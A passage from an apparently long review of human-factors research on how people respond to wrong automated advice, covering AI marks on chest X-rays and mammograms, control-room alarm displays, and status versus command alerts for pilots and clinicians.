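| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

Wrong AI results led radiologists to miss cancers they had nearly always caught without AI, but they missed fewer when the display used a box to mark suspect areas. The AI still reduced mistakes overall. The error rates imply about 17 per 90 films without AI, 14 with the AI result kept and no box, and 12 with the box.

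The rise from 2.7% probably overstates the harm. In a supplement, Bernstein and colleagues explain that they looked for films to mislabel among those that the radiologists had judged relatively well in the first session. The four chosen tumours were small or subtle, yet the radiologists had missed them less often than the other 41. Some of that success would have been luck, so the radiologists would probably have missed more of these four cancers on a second reading even without AI. This selection does not bias the comparison between box and no box, because both conditions came after the first session.

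### Why would a box reduce misses?

A box could plausibly help radiologists catch false alarms by making the AI's claim easier to check. The word "Abnormal" could refer to anything in either lung, so a radiologist who sees nothing wrong cannot tell whether the AI is mistaken or they have missed something. A box in this study covered between a sixth and a quarter of one lung. The false boxes surrounded places where crowded blood vessels or overlapping shadows could look like a tumour, and a radiologist could look there and recognise the vessels or shadows.

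However, the fall in false positives from 86.0% to 80.5%, which the paper's key points list as a benefit of the box, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The evidence was stronger for the fall in misses from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), which is odd because films that the AI called normal had no box in any session.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved radiologists effort on the films that had them, leaving more attention for the rest. They did not measure effort, and their supplement gives this idea little support. If radiologists were searching the unboxed films more carefully, they should also have made fewer mistakes on healthy films that the AI correctly called normal. Their error rate on those films was 10.3% in sessions without boxes and 9.3% in sessions with them, which is practically no change.

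The radiologists might also have learned how the AI went wrong from seeing boxes on ordinary blood vessels, and so become more suspicious of its "Normal" verdicts. But they accepted correct "Normal" verdicts as often as before, so any added suspicion would have had to be limited to the incorrect ones.

A simpler explanation is the order of the sessions. The box session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same films for the fourth time. They may not have remembered individual films, since sessions were nearly four months apart on average, but they had more practice at the task. Practice could also explain why they caught more of the cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

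### What five readers can establish

Five radiologists each read the four cancers the AI missed, giving 20 readings per session, so the fall in the miss rate from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings, and the fall in false positives to about two out of 40. The 95% confidence intervals for the miss rates, 21.5% to 46.9% without the box and 9.4% to 39.6% with it, overlap widely. With only four cancers, one unusually easy or hard tumour could also change the result.

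The strongest evidence for the box comes from the earlier measures of discernment (d′) and caution (c). If recommending a CT scan counts as accepting an "Abnormal" verdict, d′ was about 0.6 without the box and 1.2 with it, while c was about −1.4 both times. Before seeing any AI output, the radiologists had read the same films with a d′ of about 1.2. By these figures, the verdict alone made them less discerning, and adding the box returned them to their unaided level. But the estimates depend on small differences between very high acceptance rates, and the session-order problem affects them too.

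All six radiologists worked at one site and co-wrote the paper, though the researchers had deceived them about the study's purpose. They read only frontal views and answered only yes or no, so a radiologist could have recommended a scan because of the wrong part of the lung. The experiment justifies a larger one with the sessions in random order, but it does not establish that boxes protect radiologists from AI misses.

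### Keeping the AI's verdict on file

The comparison between keeping and deleting the AI result is less open to practice effects because three of the five radiologists had the "keep" session first and two had the "delete" session first. Without a box, they recommended needless scans for 86.0% of the false-alarm films when the result stayed on file and 80.5% when the company would delete it (p = 0.03). The miss rates were 33.0% and 26.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.13).

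Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI when its result is kept on record. If a radiologist dismisses an "Abnormal" result and the patient turns out to have cancer, the record is evidence of an ignored warning. Recommending a scan after a "Normal" result carries less legal risk, so this explanation fits false alarms better than misses. Keeping the result had a small effect on both kinds of error. The effect could be larger in a hospital, where radiologists can be sued, but the experiment didn't measure this. It also had no session in which a box marked the suspect area and the AI's result was deleted.

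### Boxes compared with similar past cases

A much larger experiment compared boxes with another way of explaining the AI's advice. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, read eight chest X-rays each. The physicians looked at each X-ray before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right about three-quarters of the time. A "local" explanation put a box around the part of the image that mattered most to the diagnosis, while a "global" one showed similar images from earlier patients.

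When the AI's advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with a box marking the suspect area and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with a box and 26.1% with similar cases, with no evidence of a real difference between the two. Boxes reduced the time physicians spent on the advice, and that time did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

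Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly physicians sided with or against the AI. Physicians decided faster with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. This suggests that people check a boxed claim less thoroughly, but the boxes may instead have made checking easier. The accuracy figures give little sign that the faster decisions were worse.

At the study's rate of wrong advice, physicians would be correct about 75% of the time with boxes and 70% with similar cases. Taken at face value, the figures imply that boxes would produce more correct answers unless at least three-quarters of the advice was wrong. Similar cases could still be the better choice if following bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

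These results don't contradict Bernstein and colleagues, who compared a box with the AI's verdict alone. When the AI is wrong, a box could be better than no explanation but no better than showing similar cases. Together, the two experiments give some evidence that boxes help when the AI is right, but no dependable evidence that they help people catch its errors.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. Pesapane and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect radiologists from wrong AI advice about mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with an AI category for how suspicious each one looked, and finally with both the category and a heat map. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the categories up or down by one step.

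Radiologists who saw the AI's category before making their own decision followed an altered category in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without a heat map and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with one. The proportion also halved when they made a decision first and could then revise it. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0%, while the most experienced still followed about one altered category in six.

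These differences are large, but the heat map came last for everyone, as the box did in Bernstein's experiment. Altering the category by hand may also have made the heat map unusually helpful. If the map still showed what the original AI had responded to, it could contradict the false category beside it. When an AI makes its own mistake, its heat map may highlight the wrong tissue and so agree with the error. The experiment therefore may not show what happens when the heat map and the advice are both wrong.

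An earlier experiment suggests that offering a heat map is not enough to help readers catch AI errors. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The interface included a heat map that could be on or off. The first ten suggestions were right, which helped to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

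Those falls come from comparing different mammograms, some of which may have been harder to categorise, and the results do not show whether errors would have been more common without a heat map. A heat map shows only where the AI found something, whereas the category also reflects how worrying the finding is. A radiologist can therefore agree that a spot deserves attention but have no way to check why the AI chose one category instead of the next. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, radiologists said that one type of explanation helped them verify individual lesions but not the reasoning behind the AI's overall classification.

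Marking the suspect area can lead readers to look again or simply to defer to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed a mammogram's category after seeing AI output. Their answers were split fairly evenly among three groups: they had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, they trusted the AI more than their own judgment, or they had other or unclear reasons.

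### Do readers search unmarked areas less?

A radiologist can follow a mark correctly and still make an omission error by missing a second tumour elsewhere, much as a soldier with a headset cue can miss an unmarked threat. If the AI marks nothing, the radiologist may also make an omission error by searching the image less carefully.

Concern about these errors predates current AI. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is older software that marks suspicious parts of a mammogram. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues of cancers that the CAD program had missed. People reading with CAD correctly reported a cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for a separate group reading without it. We can't tell from the diagnoses alone whether the CAD group never looked at the tumours or looked and dismissed them.

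Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms with and without AI. The AI put circles or diamonds around suspicious areas and gave each a score up to 100. Total reading time hardly changed with AI, but radiologists looked closely at less of the breast area (9.5%, down from 11.1%) and spent longer on the areas containing lesions (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4).

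The radiologists searched the rest of the breast less. But their overall accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gommers suggests in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that a low AI score probably reassured them, while a high score prompted a second look. These results combine all 150 mammograms, so they do not show whether the narrower search made radiologists miss cancers when the AI was wrong.

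Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this on mammograms chosen to include many AI errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The median share of the 14 AI-missed cancers that readers caught fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. But readers correctly cleared more of the 14 healthy mammograms with false marks, 39% with the AI compared with 21% alone.

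False marks may make readers less likely to report cancer when the marks carry low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three false marks, two scored at 35 out of 100 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The mark may draw attention to an area while the low score reassures readers who had already been worried about it.

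Readers may also have become less willing to recall patients in general. They recalled fewer women with unmarked cancers (39%, down from 71%) and fewer healthy women with false marks (61%, down from 79%). The drop was larger for unmarked cancers, so the absence of a mark probably contributed as well. The AI session always came second, so repeating the task could also have caused the change.

The eye-tracking results are consistent with readers searching less, but the change was small. On mammograms with cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 when working alone. Over 25 seconds, the typical reading time for a mammogram with no marks, the difference is less than one fixation, which hardly seems enough to explain a 32-point fall in cancers caught. Readers may have looked in different places, or looked at the cancers and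 dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. An average rate for the whole image cannot show which happened.

In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues' conclusion that readers reviewed false marks more quickly and superficially, while correct marks did not change how they looked at the image. A quick review may have been enough for many false marks, since readers became better at clearing those mammograms.

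### When boxes widened the search

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on search in chest X-rays. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, they had three radiologists read 180 films with boxes marking suspect areas and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box, but they took longer overall and viewed 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding quickly and then verifying thoroughly.

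The session with boxes always came first, however, so the radiologists may have hurried through the films the second time. The main eye-tracking analysis also left out films on which the boxes were wrong or missing. Each radiologist read 12 films with a lesion but no box and 12 healthy films with a false box, and an average could hide much of what the study found on them.

| Radiologist | Typical reading time with a correct box | Unboxed lesions found: without boxes → with boxes | Falsely boxed films cleared: without boxes → with boxes |
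|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 seconds | 7 → 8 | 12 → 11 |
| 2 | 5.2 seconds | 8 → 2 | 7 → 2 |
| 3 | 13.2 seconds | 5 → 7 | 12 → 10 |

Radiologist 2 almost always reported a lesion when a film had a box and no lesion when it didn't. With boxes, this radiologist caught 81% of all lesions and cleared 82% of healthy films, close to the 80% accuracy the researchers had set for the boxes on both measures. The other two found slightly more of the unboxed lesions in the session with boxes. Radiologist 2 was also by far the fastest and, on correctly boxed films, looked over a smaller part of the lungs than the others. Reading style may matter more here than the box, though three people are too few to show how common either pattern is.

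The benefits of AI support can also outweigh the errors that marks cause. The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases* describes a randomised trial of 100,000 Swedish women. Screening with AI found 81% of cancers at screening, compared with 74% for the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI highlighted suspicious findings, but it also decided which mammograms needed two readers, so the trial cannot show how much the marks contributed.

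### How radiologists weigh a prediction without a mark

In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The estimates came with no marks on the image. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The problem was therefore more complicated than radiologists trusting AI too much, and a display that made them more sceptical would not necessarily help.

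Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two sources of evidence. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The "own odds" are the radiologist's odds of disease before seeing the AI's estimate. The "AI evidence" is how much more likely that estimate would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. The weights b and d measure how heavily the radiologist counts each source. An ideal reasoner first adjusts the AI evidence for anything the radiologist has already taken into account, then gives both sources a weight of 1.

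The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI then gives an estimate that is four times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent. If the two sources were independent, the odds would rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the AI responded only to the same shadow, its estimate would add nothing new and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A radiologist who treats the estimate as independent evidence but gives it half weight would multiply the odds by √4 instead of 4, arriving at 6 to 1, or 86%. Despite the discount, that is too high if the AI responded only to the shadow.

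This helps reconcile the finding with experiments in which wrong advice caused many errors. People can give an AI less weight than it deserves overall and still make wrong decisions because of it in some cases. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, AI assistance would still be beneficial if people only underweighted it, and the harm arises when they count the same evidence twice.

A mark might reduce double counting by showing the radiologist that the AI had responded to a shadow they had already noticed. It might instead make the agreement feel more convincing. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could not test this because its AI gave only probabilities. To find out, researchers would need to give radiologists the same probabilities with and without marks, and record what they believed before and after seeing the AI's output.

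## In a control room, do fixed alarm positions work better than message lists?

A radiologist can check an AI's output against a single image, but a nuclear plant operator has hundreds of instruments, too many to watch at once. An alarm system therefore compares each reading with a preset limit and raises an alarm when the reading crosses it. Designers display these alarms in three main formats.

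Control rooms traditionally display alarms on a panel of tiles, small labelled windows that light up when an alarm is active. Each tile has a permanent place and stays visible when unlit. Alarms displayed this way are called spatially dedicated alarms.

A message list adds a line of text for each alarm as it occurs, with details such as the time, the component, the current reading and the limit. In a simple list, an alarm's position indicates only when it arrived. An integrated display puts alarms on a diagram of the plant, for example by turning a pump's symbol red, so the operator sees the alarm next to the related pipes and readings.

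Tiles have a fixed position, alarms on a diagram are near the raw data and mark a location, and list entries are non-spatial. Tiles take up the most room, which is a problem in advanced plants with thousands of possible alarms. A list needs space only for active alarms.

### What an alarm flood does to each format

One failure in a plant often causes others, so a single fault can set off a burst of alarms, called an alarm flood. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) cites the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes. One investigation concluded that the alarms were of little use because so many were flashing and they were placed almost at random. Fixed positions therefore don't help much unless the alarms are arranged logically.

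During an alarm flood, every alarm on a tile panel keeps its place, but a new light is hard to spot among the many already on. In a list, messages soon fill more than one screen, and a busy operator has to scroll to find the rest. On plant diagrams, the overview becomes cluttered, and alarms on a more detailed diagram stay out of sight until someone opens that diagram.

### Earlier comparisons of tiles and lists

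The most direct comparison in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review is an experiment by Kragt (1984). Twenty-four chemical plant trainees ran a simulated process with a panel of lighted windows, a screen laid out much like the panel, or a screen that listed alarms as text in sequence. They performed worst with the list and found it harder to use, and the gap was widest when many alarms were active. Kragt suggested that the trainees had trouble recognising patterns of alarms in the list. Using a screen was apparently not the problem, since one of the screens had much the same layout as the panel. The list lacked both fixed positions and a view of all the alarms at once, and either could have caused the difference.

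In a later experiment, Fink and colleagues (1992) asked 15 licensed nuclear operators to extract information from tiles, a screen display or both. The operators were faster with the tiles. The screen was most useful as a supplement that highlighted alarms unusual for the type of fault. The simulator reproduced only the alarm system, so the experiment tested how well operators could read alarms but not whether they could run a plant well.

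Reiersen and colleagues (1987) found less support for tiles. They had ten people, only four of them operators, use either tiles or an advanced display that showed alarms on an overview of the plant. Neither was clearly better for detecting abnormal events or finding the reading that had gone wrong, and the researchers saw no case for building separate tile panels. However, both systems filtered out some alarms, which may have prevented the floods of alarms in which tiles seem to help most.

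Clear wording can also matter more than showing a location. Reising and Hartsock (1989) gave 12 pilots abbreviated warning messages, full messages, or full messages with a picture of where to find the right switch. The pilots did better with full messages than with abbreviated ones, but adding the picture did not help further.

### The Halden experiment

O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000), who wrote the commission's report, ran a more realistic experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Six crews from Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant worked in a full control-room simulator based on their own plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, and the 12 operators averaged about ten years of control-room experience.

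The crews used three displays. The all-tile display spread about 1,400 alarms over eight screens. The mixed display used tiles only for important alarms and added message lists. The integrated display had the same lists and also marked important alarms on plant diagrams. A supplementary list of alarm details was available with every display.

The researchers did not test a display made up only of message lists because earlier findings led them to consider it unacceptable for the number of alarms involved. The experiment compared displays that relied on fixed positions to different degrees, so it cannot show whether tiles are better than lists.

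The researchers also varied how many alarms the crews saw and what happened to the ones taken off the main display. They tested eight of the possible combinations:

| Display | All alarms shown | About 50% fewer | About 75% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | Yes | Removed alarms hidden | Not tested |
| Key tiles and lists | Yes | Removed alarms hidden, or listed separately | Removed alarms hidden, or listed separately |
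| Diagrams and lists | Not tested | Removed alarms hidden | Not tested |

Each crew ran 16 trials of 30 to 45 minutes, with one simpler fault (such as a turbine trip) and one more complex fault (such as a ruptured steam generator tube) for each combination. The researchers scored how close the plant came to its best achievable state, and an expert checked off the actions each crew completed. The researchers also paused each trial three times and blanked the screens while the operators answered questions about the state of the plant and rated their workload.

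Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively. Display, alarm reduction and the treatment of removed alarms had no significant effect on the score for the state of the plant. The expert's scores varied with the display and the amount of reduction, but the effects depended on the fault's complexity. Workload also varied with the combination of display and fault complexity.

Even these effects are weak evidence, because the researchers ran many statistical tests and counted a result as significant if p was below 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. They warned that some of the effects were bound to be spurious.

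### What the operators preferred

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report gives the 12 operators' rankings of the displays:

| Display | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Key tiles and lists | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagrams and lists | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The operators strongly supported fixed positions for important alarms, but half of them ranked the display with the most fixed positions last. They liked recognising an alarm by its position without reading it, and found fixed tiles much better than lists when there were many alarms. One operator began the study thinking tiles were old-fashioned and ended it preferring them for key alarms. But when nearly everything had a tile, new alarms were sometimes hard to find.

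Operators wanted tiles early in a disturbance, to see what was wrong and where. Later they wanted lists to work out what had started it, because tiles did not show the order in which the alarms had occurred. During an alarm flood, they sometimes had difficulty finding the list message that matched a particular tile.

Operators found that the integrated display made it easier to see how an alarm related to the rest of the plant, but they disliked having some alarms hidden on lower-level diagrams. The symbols also did not show whether a reading was too high or too low, which the researchers thought an arrow could fix.

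The rankings may overstate the advantage of the mixed display. Each crew used it in ten of the 16 trials, compared with four for the all-tile display and two for the integrated one, so operators had far more practice with it. It was also the only display they saw with 75% fewer alarms. Some operators may have ranked it first because they were used to it or because they had seen it with fewer alarms.

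### Hiding alarms or listing them separately

The researchers removed about half the alarms by cutting nuisance alarms, which don't require anyone to do anything. These included messages that only reported equipment status, alarms from equipment that was not running, and alarms for readings that crossed a limit only briefly. They raised the reduction to about 75% by also removing redundant alarms. For example, if the water in a steam generator is above its "high-high" limit, a second alarm for the "high" limit adds no information.

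Suppression removed alarms from the main display, but operators could call them up. Dynamic prioritisation moved the alarms to a low-priority list on a separate screen, where they made no sound. Ten of the 12 operators preferred suppression. They found little of use in the low-priority list and worried that it might distract someone or that someone in a hurry might read the wrong list.

Ten of the 12 operators also ranked the 75% reduction first, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. None identified any important information that the rules had removed. But some worried that the rules might go wrong in other situations, and one preferred the maximum reduction only assuming its logic was completely correct. The performance measures changed little even at the maximum reduction, so these results do not show that operators performed better with fewer alarms.

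Removing redundant alarms could also make a wrong alarm harder to catch. Suppose the system reports that a pump has stopped. A real stoppage should cause low flow, so if no low-flow alarm follows, the operator has reason to doubt the first alarm. If the system hides low-flow alarms whenever it reports a stopped pump, the operator loses that clue. The operator can still check the flow reading, but has to think to do so.

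Suppression also makes a dark tile ambiguous, because the condition may be absent or the system may have hidden its alarm. An operator who wrongly assumes the condition is absent could make an omission error. The Halden operators did not want individuals to change the level of reduction during a shift, because a colleague might misread the display. They also opposed deleting alarms completely, because they used them after events such as a reactor shutdown to confirm that everything expected had happened. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), which revised the agency's design guidance, stressed access to suppressed alarms and to information that lets operators confirm whether an alarm is valid.

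### Why did the displays make so little difference?

O'Hara and colleagues concluded that the displays were all well designed and that skilled crews adapted to their weaknesses. The simulator offered plenty of other information, including trend graphs and detailed diagrams. Operators said they abandoned the message list when it filled up and used the tiles instead. One operator stopped using the alarm system once he understood the disturbance, and worked from the process displays.

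Another possible reason is that six crews are too few. If five crews had done better with one display and one had done worse, a count of wins would give p = 0.22, which is not significant. Comparing scores is more powerful, but even at the 0.1 threshold, a paired comparison of six crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is very large, about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Crews also met different faults with different displays, and some faults within each complexity group were much harder than others, which would have obscured differences between the displays.

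The researchers considered whether a confounded design, unsuitable scenarios or poor measures could explain the result, and rejected all three. They did not discuss the number of crews. Operators described adapting to the displays, so adaptation is a plausible explanation, but the results don't show that it cancelled out the differences between displays. The study could have missed a moderately worse display.

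The researchers suggested testing crews with no alarm system, and with only the alarm system. If crews performed about as well without alarms, that would support the idea that they can get the information they need elsewhere. It would also be encouraging for overriding wrong alarms, because an operator who turns to the process displays sees the raw data. Crews in an older control room, with less information, might depend more on the alarms.

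### Prioritised alarms and an AI aid

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested many more people, though most were chemical engineering students rather than professional operators. They divided 92 participants into four groups of 23 and had them run a simulated formaldehyde plant with different levels of support. The first group had no alarm prioritisation. The second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, along with paper procedures. The third had the same system with procedures on screen. The fourth also had an AI decision aid, which detected faults early, described their possible consequences and gave shortened recovery steps.

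The analysis covers 87 participants, who each faced three faults. In the two scenarios without an alarm flood, participants with the AI aid reacted and recovered faster than those who had only on-screen procedures. They also had fewer alarms, and in one scenario their adjustments were more accurate. Failure rates did not differ significantly between these two groups.

The third scenario did include an alarm flood. A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and participants had to keep it under control for 18 minutes. Those with prioritised alarms failed less often than those without (p = 0.034). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study ran 31 tests comparing these two groups, enough to produce one or two results below 0.05 by chance. Adding the AI aid did not significantly change the failure rate (p = 0.176).

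Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the flood scenario, the models disagree about which group did best:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm prioritisation | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI aid | 31% | 45% |

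The paper concludes that prioritised alarms with paper procedures worked best in the flood, which matches the Bayesian network but not the regression. The regression appears to code group as a single number from 1 to 4. If so, it assumes a steady trend from each group to the next, which could explain why success rises so smoothly. The network can represent a less regular pattern, but each group had only 21 to 23 people. Failure rates with paper and on-screen procedures did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.555). The evidence doesn't establish that paper procedures were better, or that the AI aid helped or hurt during a flood.

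The number of alarms was the strongest predictor of failure in the network. The alarms may not have caused the failures, since a participant who loses control of the plant will set off more alarms.

The study did not vary alarm positions, and it reports no trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. In the simplest scenario, participants with the aid opened fewer procedures. Opening fewer procedures is efficient when the advice is correct, but may make bad advice harder to notice.

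### Did these studies test wrong alarms?

The results above are mainly about detecting and handling real plant faults. None gives the rate at which operators rejected wrong alarms, so there is no way to calculate discernment (d′) or caution (c) for tiles, lists or diagrams. Nuisance alarms are not a substitute. When low pressure sets off an alarm during a normal start-up, the reading is correct and the alarm is merely irrelevant. (A later section covers what happens when false alarms are frequent.)

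Tiles could plausibly help operators catch a wrong alarm because they also show which alarms have not gone off. If a fault normally lights four neighbouring tiles and only one is lit, an experienced operator may notice that the other three are not. A message list shows only active alarms, so the operator has to remember which others should be there. Kragt's finding about patterns fits this idea, but it came from ordinary alarm handling.

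Alarms on a diagram might help by drawing attention to related equipment. But an alarm and the reading beside it often come from the same sensor. If that sensor fails, the two will still match, and the operator may take the reading as confirmation. To catch the error, the operator needs a separate measurement, such as the flow further down the pipe, and that may be on another screen.

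## Should an alert report a condition or recommend an action?

Most control-room alarms report a condition, such as low flow in a cooling pipe, and leave the operator to decide what to do. The engine-fire message in Skitka's scenario also recommended turning off the engine. A status display reports a condition, while a command display tells the operator what to do. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a collision-avoidance aid for ships, treats this as a difference in the "degree of automation", which is higher when an aid advises an action as well as diagnosing the situation. According to the study, most earlier research on what makes people depend on these aids used only the diagnostic kind.

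A command saves the operator from having to work out a response, but it may be harder to check than a report. A pilot who reads "No. 1 engine on fire" can compare the claim with the No. 1 gauges. No gauge shows whether "turn off No. 1" is correct, so the pilot must first work out what fault would justify the instruction and then look for signs of it. If pilots in a hurry skip this check, wrong commands should do more harm than wrong reports.

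### Pilots flying in ice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested this with in-flight icing. Ice can disrupt the airflow over either the wings or the tailplane and cause a stall. The two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps.

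Pilots often have little evidence about which problem they face. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see every surface, especially the tail, and an autopilot can hide the effect of ice on the controls.

In the experiment, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a motion simulator. There was ice on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight and nowhere in four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that reported where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The aid was right 70% of the time. Pilots had to respond while descending, which left little time to work out the problem or recover from a mistake.

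Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, and the harm was greatest with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, report stall rates of 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They don't break these rates down by display, so they don't show how much worse the command display was.

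At 70% accuracy, the rates imply stalls on about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), more than with no aid. If pilots kept responding the same way, the aid would reduce stalls only when it was wrong less than about 17% of the time.

Wrong status displays also did harm. A pilot who believes a false report of ice on the tail will choose the wrong recovery even if the display doesn't recommend one. However, the simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that icing causes, and a pilot could compare that with the reported location. This may be why the status display did less harm.

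Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues made an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where an immediate response may be worth the risk of a wrong one. The experiment had only nine pilots per display, so it gives a poor estimate of the size of the difference between the two displays.

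### Adding a recommendation to the same information

The command display did not show pilots where the aid had located the ice, so they had less to check than pilots with the status display. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by keeping the information the same and varying only whether a recommendation came with it.

The 142 participants, students at the University of Western Australia, chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 120 search missions. The best choice depended on how long each vehicle would take, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Conditions such as traffic could change these factors, and their importance varied by mission. For half the missions, the system recommended a vehicle by outlining it in yellow and showing it larger than the other. The recommendation was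 wrong on 17.5% of those missions.

Two-thirds of the students also saw charts of the system's calculations, with and without recommendations. After choosing a vehicle, they had three seconds to say whether the calculations were accurate. (Some calculations contained errors too small to change the recommendation.)

| Measure | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct vehicle chosen | 85% | 89% |
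| Average time for a correct choice | 17.4 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Calculations correctly judged accurate or inaccurate | 94% | 93% |

Following every recommendation would have given the students a score of 82.5%, so to reach 89% they must have rejected at least 37% of the wrong ones on average. They also did better with the recommendations than they or the system did alone.

Gegoff and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that people examine information less closely when they also have a recommendation. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it amounts to less than one extra misjudgment in 60 missions. The effect could be larger outside the laboratory, because the study's conditions would have encouraged the students to keep checking. They had up to a minute for each choice, learned after every mission whether they and the system had been right, and had to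 judge the system's accuracy each time.

Among the students who saw the charts, those choices were correct 86% of the time without a recommendation and 91% with one. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the charts to be more useful without a recommendation, because they thought people would then study them harder. The results leaned the other way, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. The study found no sign that withholding the recommendation improved decisions in this task.

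### Trauma teams and borderline cases

An alert that accurately reports a condition can still leave its user unsure what to do. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied emergency clinicians, who have little time for checking when they decide whether an injured child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When the researchers showed early designs to physicians, one complained that a "medium risk" label would leave them wondering whether the system was recommending treatment.

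In the main experiment, 35 clinicians from six health systems worked through 12 vignettes based on real cases, most of them difficult. For each one, they listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended. Three vignettes came with no AI support. Three had a display that collected the patient's details during the report and highlighted abnormal ones. The other six had the same display, but when the report ended it also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each of the two treatments. Of the 12 recommendations each clinician could receive, nine were right and three were wrong. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes.

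After excluding one clinician who had technical problems, Mastrianni and colleagues analysed 816 decisions. They compared the odds of a correct decision under each kind of support:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone vs no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendations vs no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
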